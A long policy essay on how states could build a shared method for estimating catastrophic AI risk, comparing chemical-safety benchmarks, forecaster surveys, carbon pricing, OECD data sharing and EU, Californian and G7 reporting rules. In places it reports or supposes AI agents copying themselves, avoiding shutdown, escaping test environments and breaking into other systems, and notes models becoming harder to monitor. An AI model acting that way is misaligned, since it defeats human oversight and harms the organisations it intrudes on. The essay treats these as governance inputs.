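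Much of that gap arose because the teams had assumed pipe lengths anywhere from 10 to 900 metres, and one had assumed that the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. They had also used different databases of failure rates, or chosen different numbers from the same database. Some had left out valves or damage from outside. The organisers then gave every team the same pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

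| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest estimate, teams' own site data | Highest ÷ lowest estimate, common site data |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

The results for pipes support the optimists, although the design of the exercise caused part of the problem, because the scenarios were ambiguously worded and the teams had little contact with plant staff.

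The result for the truck's unloading arm is less encouraging, because one team's estimate was still about 350 times the next highest. That team had split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Failure records existed only for the first cause, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without this team, the spread would have been about 40-fold. But its estimate isn't necessarily wrong, since it may have included likely causes that the others missed. AI assessors who thought of a plausible route to disaster with no data behind it would also have to choose between guessing its probability and leaving it out.

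For the truck's tank, the spread of estimates grew because one team's new figure was more than 600 times its old one. The teams had common data about the site, but that did not stop them from changing their minds about other parts of the estimate.

The teams agreed much better on the order of the risks. In the first round, all six teams that estimated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as least likely. The seventh team counted the safety barriers that would have to fail, without judging how reliable each one was, and ranked the same accident among the most likely. This is a good argument for agreeing at least on the type of method.

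Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall held it, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof broke. The teams' estimates of how far away the gas could kill ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres.

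Even so, every team that calculated the overall risk found that the plant exceeded the Dutch limit. The organisers had invented a dense population around the plant. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, the limit was ten people affected, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000.

### One analysis and one computer program

In a third exercise, the JRC standardised much more of the process. Regulators and risk experts from new EU members and candidate countries reviewed the same finished analysis of a plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol, and the organisers put each reviewer's changes into the same software. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) reports that the reviewers' opinions still varied no less than in the earlier exercises.

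For the worst sulphur dioxide accident, the reviewers preferred a frequency about 100 times higher than the original. The consultant who had supplied the original frequencies objected that existing data probably couldn't support some of their preferences. The reviewers also disagreed about which formula to use to estimate the harm from a given dose of gas or heat, and this choice strongly affected the final risk estimate.

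This is the best industrial evidence for the pessimists, because the reviewers shared a structure, a computer program and a full set of starting values. But they also argued about the wrong things, paying little attention to how quickly the operator would react to a leak, which affected the result more than other inputs did. States could avoid this by varying each input before discussion starts to see which ones most affect the result, so that experts spend their time on those.

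### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to narrow a strong disagreement among 22 participants about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and published the results in 2024. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

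The two groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives the medians from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
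| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups' estimates still differed more than 160-fold at the end, and some of the small convergence came from events outside the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

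Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. They also largely agreed about whether powerful AI was coming. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that less intelligent species have often gone extinct because a more intelligent one arrived.

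One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, by 2030, that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger, and several years without one would have reassured the concerned group. But learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

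In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic who starts with an estimate of 1% might go up to 3.4% if the answer to a question is yes and down to 0.4% if it is no. Such a question would be worth asking, but either answer would still leave the sceptic far from a concerned participant at 25%.

The project was a hard test of the optimists' view because the Institute chose people who disagreed and asked them a question that would be resolved only once. National panels that estimated the risk of smaller disasters over shorter periods might converge more. Still, the project is strong evidence that careful people can understand each other's reasons and keep their own estimates.

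### How forecasters' views have moved since

Events have since brought some forecasters closer together. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved, although 74% of the participants moved by a point or less.

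That question was about the size of AI's impact, not its danger. The two groups almost agreed on the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, predicting about three and a half hours. METR measured three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open. Superforecasters then expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, so they were no longer more cautious than the experts about progress.

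In May and June 2026, superforecasters gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and experts gave 62%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. It gives no comparable figure for superforecasters, so it is unclear whether the earlier gap between the two groups on the worst outcomes has narrowed.

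These conditional forecasts suggest that some disagreement will fade. If two people differ about the risk of catastrophe only because they expect different rates of progress, they should move closer as the actual rate becomes clear. Both surveys ended before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so neither could measure the effect of that event, which was much closer to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for in 2023.

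### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

Some inputs that look technical reflect a decision about whose harm matters. The US government's "social cost of carbon" puts a price on the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Officials use models to estimate the extra warming and the damage it does over centuries, then convert future damage into today's money with a discount rate. Damage of $1,000 in a hundred years counts as $52 today at a rate of 3% a year, but only $1.15 at 7%.

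The Obama administration averaged the results of three models and counted damage anywhere in the world. The first Trump administration kept those models but counted only damage to the United States, and it reported results at discount rates of 3% and 7%.

| Estimate | Whose harm counts | Discount rate | Cost per tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration | Everyone's | 3% | About $50 |
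| First Trump administration | Americans' | 3% | About $7 |
| First Trump administration | Americans' | 7% | About $1 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | Everyone's | 3% | $51 |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | Everyone's | 2% | $190 |

The price fell about fiftyfold between the first and third rows without any new finding about the climate. Leaving out foreign harm divided it by about seven, and the higher discount rate divided it by about seven again.

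The estimate rose to $190 partly because the agency used newer models and evidence on damage. At a discount rate of 2.5%, the new models raised the estimate from $76 to $120. On that rough comparison, the scientific updates account for a factor of about 1.6 and the lower discount rate for about 2.4. In 2025 the second Trump administration disbanded the group that produced the interagency estimates and told agencies to stop pricing these emissions unless the law required it.

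Using a 7% rate to decide how much harm to future people counts is a value judgement, although its supporters could point to the average return on private investment, which is a fact about markets. Excluding harm outside the United States is also a value judgement, even if the models need data to estimate how much of the damage falls on Americans.

A yearly ceiling on AI risk would avoid most of the problem of discounting, but states would still have to agree on whether to count harm to foreigners. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If an AI-enabled pandemic killed 10,000 people worldwide, in proportion to each country's population, an estimate that counted only Americans would include about 400 of those deaths.

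The pessimists can cite the carbon price as a case where a shared method did not produce a stable number. But because the inputs were published, people could easily see why the number had changed, and that the change did not reflect a government finding that warming was almost harmless.

### Data, rare events and values

Jackson and colleagues distinguish open problems in AI risk modelling caused by missing data from those caused by conceptual disagreement or institutional barriers. States negotiating a method may find it more useful to sort disputes by what could settle them.

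| Dispute | Example | What could end it | What a shared method can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over available or obtainable data | How often a model completes a test attack | Measurement | Make the results comparable and bring the estimates together |
| Over rare events | The yearly chance that AI escapes control and kills thousands | Perhaps nothing for decades | Isolate the uncertain step and record what would change each side's estimate |
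| Over values | Whether foreign deaths count as much as domestic ones | Negotiation | Separate the choice from the evidence and show its effect |

Data can settle a dispute even when models' predictions differ widely at first. Between 2021 and 2024, 21 groups modelled how ammonia gas spreads, and the organisers compared the results with field trials from the 1980s and 1990s, according to ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III*. In slides by HSE (2022), Britain's safety regulator, the predictions from one family of models differed by a factor of 10 to 100. But some matched the measurements well, so the modellers could see which models needed work.

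States would have to decide in advance what counts as an answer to a forecasting question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The US order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026 didn't count, because the model had already been released. If the question had been worded more loosely, two governments could have disagreed about whether the order counted.

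For rare events, a shared method can settle disagreements about the steps that can be measured. Testers can measure whether an AI agent tries to avoid shutdown, even if nobody can measure how often that would lead to mass deaths. The remaining disagreement may also come from scenarios that only one side has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues distinguish events that have happened, events people have imagined and events nobody has imagined yet, and propose writing new scenarios regularly to shrink the last group. States can combine estimates that still differ, but doing so wouldn't mean that anyone had changed their mind.

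More experts or better tests would not help settle disagreements about values, so a shared method should keep value choices out of the expert questionnaire. Each government could state its own choice openly, and the assessors could report the total under each one, as they could have done for the carbon price.

Sorting inputs into findings and value judgements can itself cause arguments, as the 7% discount rate shows. A government may prefer to present a value judgement as a finding, since a finding is harder to bargain over.

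### Why it helps to know where the dispute is

Suppose two states use the same formula to estimate deaths from biological attacks. Both expect ten attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success. State A puts each attempt's chance of success at 0.3% and counts every death. State B puts it at 0.2% and counts only its own citizens, who make up a tenth of the victims. The ceiling is 100 expected deaths a year.

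| | State A's chance of success (0.3%) | State B's chance of success (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths count | 300 | 200 |
| Only State B's citizens count | 30 | 20 |

State A reports 300 deaths and State B reports 20, but their decisions differ because they disagree about whose deaths count. Under either scientific estimate, the total is over the ceiling if all deaths count and under it if only State B's citizens count. More research on the chance of success would be unlikely to change either decision unless it moved the estimates a long way, so the states would do better to negotiate over whose deaths to include.

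States can sometimes leave a dispute over the probability unresolved. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, because both are far too high. People who accept this can act without first agreeing on the probability.

However, openness would require State B to say publicly that it gives no weight to foreign deaths. That might shame it into changing its position, but it might also make compromise harder than if both governments had kept arguing about the chance of success.

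## Must national methods be identical, or is mutual recognition enough?

States that disagree about some inputs can still use much of each other's work. Under harmonization, all states adopt the same method, while under mutual recognition each keeps its own and accepts results that others produce under theirs. A middle option sets minimum requirements for everyone and lets each state add more. Aviation works roughly this way, because states accept each other's airworthiness certificates if the issuing state's standards meet an international minimum.

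### One chemical test for 45 countries

Testing a new pesticide ingredient for health and environmental effects costs a company about €21.5 million, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. If every country required its own version of the tests, the company would have to pay for them repeatedly, and more laboratory animals would die.

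The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, began its work on chemical safety in 1971 with individual substances such as mercury. But thousands of new chemical products were reaching the market each year, so governments turned to common tools for testing them. In 1981 they adopted a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data.

The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* describes the system's two sets of rules. Test Guidelines specify the methods for testing a chemical. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how to run the laboratory, from calibrating equipment to archiving results. If a laboratory in one member country follows both, regulators in all the others must accept its data "for assessment purposes".

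Regulators also need a reason to trust foreign laboratories. Since 1989, each country has had to inspect its test facilities and audit their studies. A Government of Canada paper explains that the duty to accept data now covers only countries that have set up an authority to do this. Every ten years, inspectors from other countries visit and evaluate each national inspection programme. A government with good reason for doubt can ask about a particular laboratory. Companies can tell the OECD if a country rejects a study that followed the rules.

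Each government still draws its own conclusion. Countries set their own levels of protection, so one regulator could ban a pesticide and another could allow it after reading the same study.

The OECD estimates that its chemical safety programme saves €309 million a year, after costs of about €8 million. The estimate is rough and relies on industry surveys, which suggested that without the programme a second country would reject 30–35% of the test data from the first. But even if the true savings were a tenth as large, they would be nearly four times the costs.

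Mutual Acceptance of Data uses both approaches. Laboratories use the same methods and states recognise each other's inspections, but governments make their own decisions. An AI version could cover test logs, settings and scores without obliging any state to accept another's estimate of the risk.

Some features of the OECD's chemical testing system would be hard to copy for AI. A chemical is the same substance in every laboratory, but two laboratories could test different versions of an AI model under the same name, because developers can change a model without renaming it. A review every ten years would also be far too slow. The OECD warns that agreement on chemical test methods may become slower as the issues grow more complex and more parties take part.

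### What the EU Code requires

States could start from the EU Code, which already sets out a full process for assessing AI risk, although it applies to companies rather than governments. The experts who led the drafting expected it to cover only 5 to 15 developers, and they described it as a possible starting point for global standards. The table follows the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

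| Step | What a company must do | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Develop scenarios for each systemic risk | How many, and in how much detail |
| Risk modelling | Use at least state-of-the-art methods to work out how harm could come about | Which methods |
| Estimation | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Whether to use numbers or words |
| Evaluation | Get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could | Which tests to run |
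| Acceptance | Set measurable risk tiers, including one the model has not reached, and add a safety margin | Where the tiers lie, and how wide the margin is |
| Outside review | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model | Which evaluators |

Allowing estimates in words seriously hinders comparison. One of the Code's examples of an acceptable estimate is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". Suppose two companies report this, but one means a yearly chance of 0.1–1% and damage of €1–10 billion, while the other means 1–10% and €10–100 billion. The same words would then cover expected damage from €1 million to €10 billion a year.

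Companies can also skip outside review in two cases. The first is when they have searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, though they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the new model is about as safe as an earlier one that they have already assessed and found acceptable, or that was on the market before the Code came out. In that comparison, they can ignore small gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk. If each new model became the reference for the next, those gains could add up to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

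The reporting rules are stricter. By the time a company puts a model on the market, it must normally give the EU AI Office a report with its risk estimates, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and all relevant test results. It must explain how it elicited the model's abilities and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The public may get only a summary, from which the company can remove commercially sensitive details.

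### Who signed, and what has happened since August

The Code's first 26 or so signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission also lists Anthropic. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the part that matters for estimating catastrophic risk. Companies that did not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

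Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, run its own tests on a model, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover and have a model withdrawn. According to its help page for the AI Act, it prefers to start with technical discussions. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

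The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 in the Office's safety unit.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In an open letter covered in the same newsletter, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament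 and several researchers object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to verify evaluation results itself.

The Code has been in force long enough to show what companies must file, but not long enough to show whether the AI Office can tell a good estimate from a bad one.

### The overlap with California

Both the EU Code and California's SB 53 rely on a safety framework that each company writes for itself. EU signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. California requires large developers to publish theirs, and Stelling and colleagues note that the framework must cover models used only internally. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

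A company can therefore use much the same framework in Brussels and Sacramento. That saves work, but it doesn't make two companies' estimates comparable. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks and found a median score of 18% and a high of 34%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would still have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that matters most for an estimate.

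California can fine companies up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

### What the Hiroshima framework asks

The Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023 when Japan chaired the G7, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a framework for reporting on the code. Organisations answer questions about their practices and policies, and the OECD publishes their answers. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions follow the code's 11 actions and cover subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing.

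The first round produced 25 reports, including some from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the OECD found many organisations developing more sophisticated evaluation methods. That is encouraging, but two companies with sophisticated methods can still produce estimates that nobody can compare.

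Participants in an earlier pilot had noticed some of the problems and asked for fewer repetitive questions, clearer instructions and explanations of key terms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase*. They also worried about what would happen to confidential information.

Participation then stalled for a time. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, still counted 25 reporting organisations in May 2026 (CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*). Later that month the OECD launched a simpler version 2.0, with different questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that have promised to report. They include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as a preparatory school and RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport.

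The separate questions should make it easier to compare model developers. But the main aim of the revision was to bring in more organisations, especially small ones. OECD (2026) promises "comparable information on their AI practices", which is a more modest goal than comparable estimates of risk.

### Could a reader rebuild the estimate?

To check an estimate, another state would need its inputs as well as its result.

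| What the reader needs | EU report to the AI Office | EU public summary | Hiroshima report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the risk modelling | Yes | High-level description | General practices |
| Test results and settings | Yes, with samples | Not required in detail | General practices |
| Assumptions about use | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Probability and severity | Yes, but possibly in words | High-level description | Not required |
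| Risk with and without safeguards | Yes | Not required | Not required |

The AI Office could probably rebuild an estimate if the company used numbers and explained how it got from test scores to probabilities. If the company wrote only that the risk was "moderate", the Office would have to supply the missing steps. Someone with only the public summary could learn the company's conclusion but could rarely check it. A Hiroshima report would help a reader understand how a company manages risk, but not how dangerous a particular model is.

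EU confidentiality rules protect the full reports, so foreign governments have much the same access as the public. The experts who led the drafting urged the AI Office to apply what it learns to its work with other jurisdictions, while respecting trade secrets. The Office itself may not see everything, because a company can redact its report if national security law requires it to. An American developer might have to do this if the US government classified a test result.

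China is outside both arrangements. TechInformed found no Chinese companies among the Code's first signatories, and the Commission's current list includes none. The AI Act still applies to Chinese developers that offer models in the EU, so some of them may have to produce similar evidence without signing the Code. The Hiroshima framework came from the G7, and China is not a member.

Since 1997, non-OECD countries have been able to join the chemical system, Mutual Acceptance of Data, in stages. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand are now full participants. China could in principle take part in a similar system for AI tests without joining the Network or adopting the EU Code. But China is not a full participant in the chemical system, even though the OECD wants to work more closely with it because of the country's growing chemical industry.

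### One shared error or the most lenient assessor

If states used identical methods, their estimates would be easier to compare, and companies would save money. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a blog post on the OECD's website, argues that standard evaluations would make it easier for companies to operate across borders even if countries kept different rules. But a flaw in the shared method would mislead every state. In 2024 the three institutes found the faulty settings in their mathematics test only because their separate runs disagreed.

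Suppose three states test every new model. Each state has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model. These figures are invented. Assume the states' errors are independent if they use different methods and identical if they share one.

| Rule for releasing a model | Dangerous model gets through | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three states must pass it, using different methods | 0.8% | 27.1% |
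| At least two must pass it, using different methods | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three use one shared method | 20% | 10% |
| One pass is enough, using different methods | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring passes from two of three different methods works better than the shared method on both counts. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because institutes often use the same benchmarks and software and would share some errors. But states would still lose a valuable advantage if they replaced all their methods with one.

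If states recognise each other's verdicts, as in the last row, a developer that failed in one state could try the next, and a single pass would give it access to every market. A government that wanted to attract AI companies might deliberately offer an easy assessment. The EU Code already lets companies choose their outside evaluators, although they have to explain the choice to the AI Office.

States could discourage this by making developers disclose every assessment they start, including those they fail. The chemical system offers another protection. States accept each other's data but not each other's verdicts, so a lenient regulator in one country can't bind the rest. Careless laboratories could still mislead every state that accepts their data, so the system depends heavily on laboratory inspections.

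Requiring identical methods could also slow progress in a young science. If states had fixed their tests in 2024, they might have chosen the mathematics and reading tests from the Network's pilot, which were probably already too easy to show differences between the leading models. The EU Code avoids this problem by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods without naming them, but companies can then choose methods whose results can't be compared. The experts who led the drafting suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year cycle would suit definitions and reporting rules, but it may be too slow for the choice of individual tests.

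### Matching the route to the part of the estimate

States do not have to choose one route for the whole calculation.

| Part of the estimate | Most suitable route | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Event, unit and baseline | Identical | Otherwise states estimate different quantities |
| Threats | Common minimum list with national additions | One state may notice a threat that others missed |
| Automated tests | Common minimum tests and records, with national tests added | Different methods can expose errors |
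| Uplift studies | Acceptance of each other's data | Repeating them is expensive |
| Experts' probabilities | Identical questions, separate panels | Genuine disagreement stays visible |
| Decision to accept the risk | National, unless states agree a ceiling | It is a value judgement |

Mutual recognition does not make two states' figures comparable if they differ in the event, unit or baseline. Each state could publish extra figures on a baseline of its choice, as long as every state also reported figures on the common one.

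The case for accepting foreign data is weaker for automated tests than for chemicals, because automated tests cost much less to repeat. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, ten full-length runs of the UK institute's simulated network attack (100 million tokens each) would cost $10,000 in computing, plus staff time, compared with €21.5 million for a pesticide ingredient. Governments with the necessary access and skills could therefore afford to repeat the most important tests. They could all run a small common set to make their results comparable, and add tests of their own. The Network's guidance already supports common scoring with some freedom over prompts.

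Uplift studies are closer to chemical tests, because they need many participants and sometimes a laboratory. It would make sense for one state to run such a study and others to accept the data, if they had agreed on the design and could inspect the work. Each state could then decide how far the result applied to attackers in its own country.

The EU Code allows companies to rely on international standards where these cover its requirements. It also requires companies to take account of risk information from bodies such as the Network if the AI Office endorses those bodies for that purpose. The EU could therefore adopt a common list of threats or a common way of recording tests without replacing its Code.

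None of the routes solves the problem that counts of attackers are secret, so rival states could accept all of each other's test results and still reach different estimates of total risk.

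## What could states agree first?

Between September and November 2026, governments announced four initiatives that could lead toward a common method. Some promise things that an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe would need, but none commits anyone to making such an estimate.

The Paris Declaration of 9 November goes furthest. In it, nine states and nine companies commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standardized format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and risk assessments. The signatories only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, and the Declaration sets no deadlines.

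*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published in September, calls for mandatory testing before deployment and common standards. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but doesn't name any thresholds. It lists 20 countries and the European Commission as signatories. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

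The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they agreed days later to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

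It is unclear whether the November round took place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it on 24 November as due that month.

The fourth initiative is only a proposal. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims for the compact, including prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. The UK's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the US and China.

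| Initiative | Who has joined | Who is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Declaration | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK; companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | US, China, Germany, India, the EU as a body; Google and Meta |
| Call for Control | 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore; the European Commission | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India |
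| US–China dialogue | US and China | All other governments |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Norway and Singapore are not G20 members |

The only initiative that already includes the United States and China excludes everyone else.

### Agreeing what counts as an incident

The United States and China don't yet use the same name for their dialogue. Xinhua describes it as an exchange on AI's risks and benefits, while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A week after Bessent's remarks, the governments had not said publicly what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

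Some Chinese commentators want to settle these questions first. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, suggests that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report and how quickly. The commentary argues that without reports there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risk develops. That is also a good reason to start with these questions when estimating the risk.

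If AI agents escaped from test environments 40 times in a year and caused damage in two of those cases, a state that records only harmful incidents would start its estimate from two, while one that records every escape would start from 40.

States could start with the eight criteria that *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor first checks that AI was a cause and that no rule excludes the incident. The assessor then escalates it immediately, even if nobody has been harmed, if a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole a model's weights, or the developer lost control of a model. For other incidents, the assessor looks for a common cause with earlier ones, then considers how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and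 whether it is irreversible. A near miss can also lead to an alert.

Existing laws would not cover some of these events. Under California's SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. In most cases, an event must also cause harm to count under the EU's AI Act. But a developer may know that someone has stolen its model without being able to see what the thief does with it. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem for smallpox by requiring countries to report any case.

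Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. The last three included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case of military AI targeting, which existing legal exclusions ruled out. Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would raise false alarms, and governments may well want to change some of the results.

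The military exclusion could be a serious gap for the United States and China. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays a CNN report that an American analyst's chatbot produced a false finding that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. US forces had begun an operation to board the ship before a senior analyst noticed the error. Neither government has confirmed the story. If it is true, the incident is a strong candidate for an emergency channel, but a rule that excluded military uses would exclude it. Huxiu also reports that the two sides have not agreed who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security.

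### Seven steps to a number

| Step | What it needs | Who could join | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Terms and incident classes | A glossary and some past incidents to classify | Any government | Whether states mean the same thing by "loss of control" |
| 2. A short list of scenarios | Specialists in each threat | Any government | Which threats each state leaves out |
| 3. A reporting form for assumptions | Agreed fields and units | Governments and developers | Which inputs make estimates differ |
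| 4. Repeat tests of one open model | Testers and computing power | States with a testing institute | How much a score depends on the tester |
| 5. Parallel expert panels | Identical questions and enough experts | States with specialists in the threat | How far judgements differ on the same evidence |
| 6. Published ranges | Permission to publish | States that have completed the earlier steps | Which ceilings the method could enforce |
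| 7. A number | A political decision | States willing to accept a limit | How much risk governments will tolerate |

The steps are in this order because later ones depend on earlier ones. Gomez and colleagues found that an incident trigger fails if the definitions behind it are incomplete, and that definitions are of little use if nobody collects the data. Risk estimates depend on definitions and data in the same way, because experts can't say how much a test score raises the chance of an attack until they know which attack and which test.

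Three scenarios would be enough to begin with: a criminal group uses AI for ransomware attacks, a terrorist group uses it to make a pathogen, and an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another organisation's systems. States could add others, but every state would have to give a figure for each of these three or explain why it had none.

States could first agree on a form for reporting their estimates. For each scenario, a state would enter the baseline and its low, central and high values for the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. It would give the source of each value and mark anything it withheld. A government could fill in this form without changing its method. The Paris signatories have already promised a standardized format for their findings, which could include these fields.

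**Repeat tests.** Each institute would test the same copy of an open-weight model in two rounds, first under an identical protocol and then under its own. Differences in the first round would point to errors or chance, and new differences in the second would show the effect of the institutes' methods. Ruling out chance would take many runs. If a model's true success rate is 30% and two institutes each make 100 attempts, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 13 percentage points between their scores. At the illustrative price used earlier, $10 per million tokens, 100 full-length runs of the UK institute's simulated attack would cost about $100,000.

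The panels could then estimate what the agreed test results imply, and each state would publish a range.

States should estimate ranges before they agree on a limit, because the ranges show which limits would work. Suppose three states estimate that a model adds $2–20 billion, $5–40 billion and $8–60 billion of cybercrime damage a year. All three would find the model over a ceiling of $1 billion and under a ceiling of $100 billion. But a ceiling of $15 billion falls inside every range, so negotiators who had agreed on it before seeing the ranges would be unable to tell whether the model met it.

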